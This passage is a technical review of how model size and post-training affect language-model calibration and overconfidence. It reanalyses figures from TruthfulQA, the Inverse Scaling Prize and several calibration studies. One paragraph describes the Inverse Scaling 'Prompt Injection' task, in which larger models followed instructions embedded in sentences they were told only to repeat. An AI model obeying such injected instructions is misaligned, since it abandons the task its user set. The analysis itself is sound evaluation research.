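Keeping only questions on which all models have the same result has a related problem. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tested three post-trained models from different families on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the 780 questions that all three got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, so each model's accuracy was 54.3%. The larger models had worse Brier scores, which they took as a sign that larger models are worse calibrated on hard questions when accuracy is equal.

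Their own figures suggest another explanation. Confidence came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. They trained it on easy questions, so it was overconfident on hard ones. The table uses results from the version of the probe that reads this state after the model has answered. The last column assumes that mean confidence is the same on the selected questions as on all questions.

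| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) | Overconfidence on all questions | Overconfidence at 54.3% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 82% | 46 points | 28 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6% | 93% | 41 points | 39 points |
| Phi-4, 14B | 68.0% | 94% | 26 points | 40 points |

On all questions, overconfidence falls with size. Selecting the questions raises Llama's accuracy by 18 points and lowers Phi-4's by 14, which reverses their order by accuracy. The selection would also be expected to produce a large increase from 8 to 12 billion parameters and a small one from 12 to 14 billion, the pattern Hager and colleagues saw in the Brier score, so it may have produced the whole trend. Hager and colleagues also point out that the selection probably leaves only very easy and very hard questions.

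A fairer comparison would choose questions by difficulty before looking at either model's results. Other models could rate each question's difficulty. The small model would then answer an easier set and the large model a harder one, chosen so that both are right about 60% of the time. Selecting on difficulty doesn't make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, as long as its confidence accounts for difficulty. LifeEval could serve the same purpose, since its radius sets the difficulty in advance.

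### Giving every model the same statements

Another way to remove differences in outcome uncertainty is to have every model forecast the same events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this with questions from prediction markets. It compares two models by subtracting one's squared error from the other's on each market both forecast, then averaging the differences. Since the outcomes are the same for both, how often the events happen can't favour either model.

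True-or-false questions offer the same advantage for base models. In Kadavath and colleagues' version of BIG-bench, half of the statements are true whichever model judges them. Scoring the probability of "True" against whether the statement is true therefore gives an outcome uncertainty of 0.25 at every model size, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from reliability or resolution. Higher accuracy can still improve reliability. A model that always gives "True" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises, until it reaches 90%.

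Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers written by models of other sizes. Larger judges had a higher AUC on the same set of answers, even though the share of correct answers was fixed. This is the best evidence from base models that scale improves discrimination and not only accuracy. But a larger judge may do better only because it knows more of the answers. Judging its own answers is a harder test, because a model that knew the right answer would usually have given it. Larger models were generally better at judging their own answers too.

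Some of the other measures in the same work depend on accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers that it rated more than 50% likely to be true, and found that the gap grew with size. The gap could grow even if larger models were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a model always accepts, or rates above 50%, 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 2% of all its answers are right, 8% of the accepted ones are right, a gap of 6 points. If 40% of all its answers are right, 73% of the accepted ones are right, a gap of 33 points.

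AUC has its own weakness, because it can fall when a model improves. Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict success from the entropy of a model's sampled answers, assuming that the answers vary less when the model knows the solution. On programming problems, this worked less well as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but also wrote many different correct programs, so varied answers no longer indicated that a model didn't know the solution. Grouping programs by what they do, as semantic confidence groups answers by meaning, might remove this effect.

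## When are larger models more confidently wrong?

Larger models can make more high-confidence errors without being worse calibrated, because they are confident more often. Their calibration does get worse on some tests, mainly ones where common text suggests a wrong answer. The most extreme overconfidence comes from post-trained models, so mixing base and post-trained models in a comparison can make overconfidence look like an effect of size.

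### Three ways to count confident errors

"More confidently wrong" can mean that a model makes more errors at high confidence, that a larger share of its errors have high confidence, or that its confidence is further above its accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and every answer has a confidence of either 90% or 30%:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% | 100, of which 10 wrong | 600, of which 60 wrong |
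| Answers at 30% | 900, of which 630 wrong | 400, of which 280 wrong |
| All errors | 640 | 340 |
| Share of errors made at 90% | 1.6% | 18% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The large one still makes six times as many errors at 90% confidence as the small one, and these errors are a much larger share of its mistakes, but it makes barely half as many mistakes overall.

A still better model might give all 1,000 answers a confidence of 99% and get 10 wrong. It makes no more high-confidence errors than the small model, but all its errors are high-confidence ones. So as calibrated models get larger, the number of high-confidence errors can rise and later fall while their share of all errors keeps rising.

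Only the third meaning concerns calibration. If the large model got 120 of its 600 answers at 90% wrong, it would be overconfident there.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter most at high confidence. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model is right on 99% of the questions it answers with high confidence. On 1,000 such questions, it makes about 10 real mistakes, but about 40 of its answers don't match the key. About three quarters of its apparent confident errors are therefore errors in the key.

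### LLaMA with written reasoning

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning questions and plotted how many wrong answers lay above each confidence level. High-confidence answers made up a larger share of the errors in larger models and with more examples in the prompt. The samples were small, though. If a model makes 36 errors and 80% of them have high confidence, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points.

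All three LLaMA models answered the question about a curious person who is blind and paralysed incorrectly, with confidences of 0.50, 0.87 and 0.97 from the smallest model to the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model chose "hear news", which is arguably a better answer than the official one, "analyse".

The published accuracy and ECE figures allow a check on more questions. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. Its right answers can have a confidence of at most 1, so

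$$\text{average confidence in wrong answers} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{ECE}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}.$$

The table applies this to the four reasoning tasks, with four examples in the prompt. Each cell gives the results for the 7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter models, in that order.

| Task | Error rate | ECE | Minimum average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA | 59%, 44%, 36% | 0.238, 0.310, 0.283 | 0.40, 0.71, 0.79 |
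| OpenBook QA | 55%, 42%, 35% | 0.130, 0.191, 0.206 | 0.24, 0.45, 0.59 |
| Strategy QA | 44%, 38%, 33% | 0.242, 0.188, 0.161 | 0.55, 0.49, 0.49 |
| World Tree | 64%, 51%, 35% | 0.203, 0.284, 0.206 | 0.32, 0.56, 0.58 |

On Commonsense QA, the smallest model's mean confidence over all its answers was about 0.64, while the 13-billion-parameter model's mean confidence in its wrong answers was at least 0.71. The smallest model was therefore less confident in its errors, unless it was more confident when wrong than when right. For at least one task, this supports the claim about shares.

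As the models got larger, their error rates fell on all four datasets, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose on OpenBook QA, fell on Strategy QA, and rose and then fell on the other two. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the table may largely reflect how decisively each model's reasoning ends.

A higher ECE in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean more confident mistakes. On the film-review task SST-2, with eight examples and no written reasoning, ECE was 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.080 for the 30-billion-parameter model. But the larger model was wrong on only 3.6% of the sentences, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.036 of its ECE. More than half must therefore come from underconfidence.

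### Popular misconceptions

Larger models give some wrong answers higher probability because they have learned their training text better. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls false answers that are likely under the training distribution "imitative falsehoods". It contains 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

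One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model in the example, with 350 million parameters, answered "You smash a mirror." The 6.7-billion-parameter model answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the 175-billion-parameter model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

A model can reach a lower loss while becoming more confident in a false answer. Suppose two thirds of the passages that answer the question mention bad luck and one third mention broken glass. A small model gives each answer a probability of 0.10 and spreads the rest over irrelevant text. A large model gives bad luck 0.60 and broken glass 0.30. Its loss on these passages is 0.74 instead of 2.30, but its most likely answer is bad luck, the superstition.

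Lin and colleagues also scored the models without generating text. They calculated the probability of each true and false reference answer separately, then took the true answers' share of the total. In the example, this score falls from 0.50 to 0.33 even though the probability of the true answer triples. A falling score therefore shows that false answers gained probability faster than true ones, but the true ones may have gained too.

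In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller when it wrote its own answers, and the 6-billion-parameter model scored 12% lower than the 125-million one on the reference answers. The drop in written answers is partly due to how Lin and colleagues define truthfulness. They count an answer as truthful if it contains no false claim, so "No comment" and "You smash a mirror" both pass. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. This can't explain the drop on the reference answers, because evasion doesn't raise the score on that test.

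The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on it and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. However, they did not filter any questions against GPT-Neo/J, whose scores also declined with size.

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from control questions, which Lin and colleagues made by changing one to three words in each original question so that it tested ordinary trivia or common sense. Truthfulness on the control questions rose with size in every model family, so unusual phrasing is unlikely to have caused the decline on the originals. Larger models also still did worse when the researchers paraphrased the original questions.

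### When the options are visible

The decline disappeared in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues, whose prompts listed the possible answers. Their largest models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA in this format. Without the list, a question could just as well come from a page about superstitions. A list containing both the superstition and the correct answer makes the prompt resemble a quiz, and in training text the accepted answer to a quiz question is usually the true one.

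Prompt wording had a similar effect on GPT-3. An instruction to be truthful helped the 175-billion-parameter model reach 58% truthful answers, the best result of any model Lin and colleagues tested. A human participant reached 94%. Both results suggest that a large model can contain the correct information and still favour the myth when the prompt doesn't call for accuracy.

The two studies used different models as well as different formats, so they don't prove that visible options removed the decline. Kadavath and colleagues' smallest model had 0.8 billion parameters, while the smallest GPT-Neo model had 125 million. Testing one model family in both formats would separate the effect of format from the effect of model choice. New questions would be best, because TruthfulQA has been public since 2021 and recent models may have trained on its answers.

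### Familiar patterns

A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected more tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the eleven winners among 99 submissions. Most of the models they tested were base models, and they included private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that contestants could not tailor their tasks to one family. In most of the winning tasks, a familiar pattern competes with what the prompt asks for:

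| Task | What the prompt asks | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after redefining it as 462 | 4 | 3 |
| NeQA | Say what a beagle is *not* a type of | pigeon | dog |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continue A, B, A, B, A with an unexpected ending | A | B |

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline on several of these tasks to models solving an easier task contained in the intended one. On NeQA, small models can't handle the format and choose almost at random. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they confidently choose the wrong option. If still larger models can also handle the "not", accuracy should rise again, producing a U-shaped curve.

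The published results for these tasks are accuracies, but they still set a minimum for calibration error. Each task has two options, and the scoring compares only their probabilities, so confidence is never below 0.5 and ECE is at least 0.5 minus accuracy. A model whose accuracy is below chance must therefore be overconfident. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with size in most families. OPT and PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both started above chance and still ended below it.

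Low accuracy does not prove high confidence, though. In the Modus Tollens task, models judge whether a logical conclusion is valid, and the correct answer is always "Yes". Accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near 0% in larger ones. That drop could occur if the probability of "Yes" shifted only from 0.51 to 0.49 on every question. ECE would then be about 0.5 for both groups, from underconfidence in the small models and overconfidence in the larger ones, even though no answer would have high confidence.

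Prompt Injection gives more direct evidence because its score is the loss on the correct continuation. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Loss fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations. Beyond that, the larger models began to follow the injected instructions and gave the correct continuation less probability, so loss rose again.

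Each of these tasks consists entirely of exceptions to a familiar pattern, so the results don't contradict the finding that base models are calibrated on ordinary text. The instruction in the prompt should indicate that the usual pattern doesn't apply, and models fail when they give that instruction too little weight. The contest selected tasks because larger models did badly on them, so it can't show how common such failures are.

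Examples in the prompt can also create a misleading pattern. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a player has a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $5. The expected gain is $5.50, so the bet was a good one even if the player lost. But in every example in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so whether the player won gives the right label each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in general, larger and more confident models consistently choose the wrong option. The correct examples make the problem worse because they fit the wrong rule as well as the right one.

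### Do still larger models recover?

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that these declines in accuracy reversed on six of the eleven tasks when the comparison included larger models from Google's PaLM family. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy on every task either followed this U shape or stayed flat. A decline across small models is therefore a poor predictor of how a much larger model will perform.

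McKenzie and colleagues report mixed results for GPT-4. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, where the model must choose which new fact would help answer a question. But it scored below chance on Memo Trap, and below every GPT-3 model.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same effect in individual questions from standard tests. It reports that the share of questions with inverse scaling ranged from 3.9% in the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% in the reading test BoolQ. On these questions, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters were right 48% to 68% of the time, and those with 70 to 405 billion were right 41% to 54%.

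Some of this gap may come from how the questions were chosen. With thousands of questions, a small model will beat a larger one on some of them by luck, and comparing the models only on those questions will make the larger one look worse than it is. Choosing the questions with one set of runs and measuring the gap with another would give a fairer estimate. The results also measure accuracy, so they don't show how confident the larger models were in their wrong answers.

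*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons longer. Extra computation during reasoning, like extra training, can therefore make a wrong answer more likely, though the study is not about parameter count.

### Causal questions

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found far more overconfidence in some models than in others, but size explains little of the difference. The study asked seven models to classify sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

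| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean entropy (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 24.8% | 0.067 | 1.34 |
| Pythia, 7B | 25.1% | 0.131 | 1.32 |
| Pythia, 12B | 23.1% | 0.149 | 1.32 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 17.5% | 0.151 | 1.35 |
| Dolly, 7B | 24.0% | 0.363 | 0.91 |
| Dolly, 12B | 21.2% | 0.564 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, 7B | 32.8% | 0.493 | 0.29 |

Qwen gave most of its answers a confidence above 95%, although only a third of them were right. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned, even though its name contains "base", so it isn't clean evidence about base models. Its training data also differs from that of the Pythia models, so its ECE can't be attributed to size. Its higher accuracy doesn't show much skill, because about 42% of the original sentences describe no relationship, and a model that always gave that answer would have been more accurate than all seven.

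The Pythia models can be compared by size because they share their training data. ECE more than doubled from the smallest to the largest, the opposite of the trend that Zhu and colleagues found for Pythia on MMLU. Accuracy was near chance in both cases, so the effect of size on calibration evidently depends on the test even when the model can't do the task. But the larger Pythia models were not making high-confidence errors. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which is at most about 38% for each of the three models.

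Dolly models are Pythia models with instruction tuning, so comparing the two families isolates the effect of that tuning. On this task, tuning raised ECE by 0.23 at 7 billion parameters and by 0.42 at 12 billion. Without tuning, going from 7 to 12 billion parameters raised ECE by only 0.02.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report had already pointed out that post-training can harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* repeated the comparison on MMLU with a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. In the table, "tuned" means the instruction-tuned version with its usual chat format, and the last column uses the same minimum as the LLaMA table.

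| Model | Base error rate | Base ECE | Tuned error rate | Tuned ECE | Minimum average confidence in wrong answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37% | 0.066 | 31% | 0.167 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 26% | 0.057 | 21% | 0.109 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 32% | 0.043 | 27% | 0.242 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 19% | 0.040 | 17% | 0.137 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 51% | 0.062 | 42% | 0.421 | about 1 |
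| Gemma 3, 27B | 27% | 0.103 | 26% | 0.245 | 0.96 |

Tuning lowered the error rate and raised ECE in all six models. The larger tuned model always had the lower ECE, but the last column barely changes with size. The larger models seem to have lower ECE mostly because they make fewer errors, and they may be about as confident as the smaller models when they are wrong. After tuning, the smaller Gemma was almost certain of every answer it gave.

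Size had no clear effect on the base models' calibration. As size increased, ECE fell slightly in two families and rose in Gemma. Fifteen of the study's eighteen accuracy figures are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests the test used only 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05. Most of the base models have an ECE close to that, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of any effect of size.

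The study states that its ECE covers all four options, but the smaller Gemma's Brier score after tuning, 0.416, is too high to be an average over all four options at its accuracy. The figures therefore probably cover only the top answer, as assumed in the table.

The same models were also more confident in an answer when they seemed to have written it themselves. The researchers put each MMLU option in either the model's own message or the user's, then asked the model whether it was correct. P(True) averaged 16 points higher when the answer was in the model's message, though three quarters of these answers were wrong. The gap was smaller in the larger model of every family, falling from 31 to 16 points in Gemma and from 16 to 7 in Qwen3.

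Another way to isolate the effect of post-training is to keep the answers fixed and change only the model that supplies the confidence. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models answer TriviaQA questions, then measured confidence as the average token probability that either the tuned model or its base version assigned to each answer. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so any difference in ECE comes from confidence.

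| Qwen2.5 | ECE, tuned model's confidence | ECE, base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 |
| 14B | 0.269 | 0.066 |
| 32B | 0.266 | 0.054 |
| 72B | 0.209 | 0.044 |

At every size, the base model's confidence was much better calibrated than the tuned model's. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size for both, so size did not cause the tuned models' overconfidence on these questions.

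The base models were less well calibrated on harder questions. On Natural Questions, three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an ECE between 0.23 and 0.32. Post-training therefore can't be the only source of miscalibration, although these models were scoring answers that another model had written, and average token probability partly reflects how predictable the wording is.

Each stage of post-training can worsen calibration. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo2, Tan and colleagues report an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference tuning and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. Some of this miscalibration may be easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their models trained with reinforcement learning on three different tests, so much of the miscalibration was general overconfidence.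 In a choice between two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that larger and more heavily tuned models often gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question. The models differed in tuning as well as size, so the overall trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. Replacing an evasion with a wrong answer also adds an error that someone might believe, but it doesn't show the probability the model assigned to that answer.

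### Do larger models share wrong answers?

If larger models learn the same misconceptions from similar text, they should also make some of the same mistakes. TruthfulQA offers some evidence for this, since GPT-Neo/J, which had a different training set, also did poorly on questions that Lin and colleagues chose to make GPT-3 fail. Performance also declined with model size on most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks in models that the contestants had never seen. But in both cases the researchers had looked for questions with a tempting wrong answer, so the overlap may be smaller on ordinary tests.

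In the causal study, each model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to different paraphrases of a sentence, for 60% to 75% of the questions. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suggest that those sentences are ambiguous, but a bias toward one kind of answer would produce the same result. In either case, rephrasing a question for the same model would often fail to expose the error.

When models share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and they agree on a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, so at least 98% of the answers they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, and only 90% of those answers are right.
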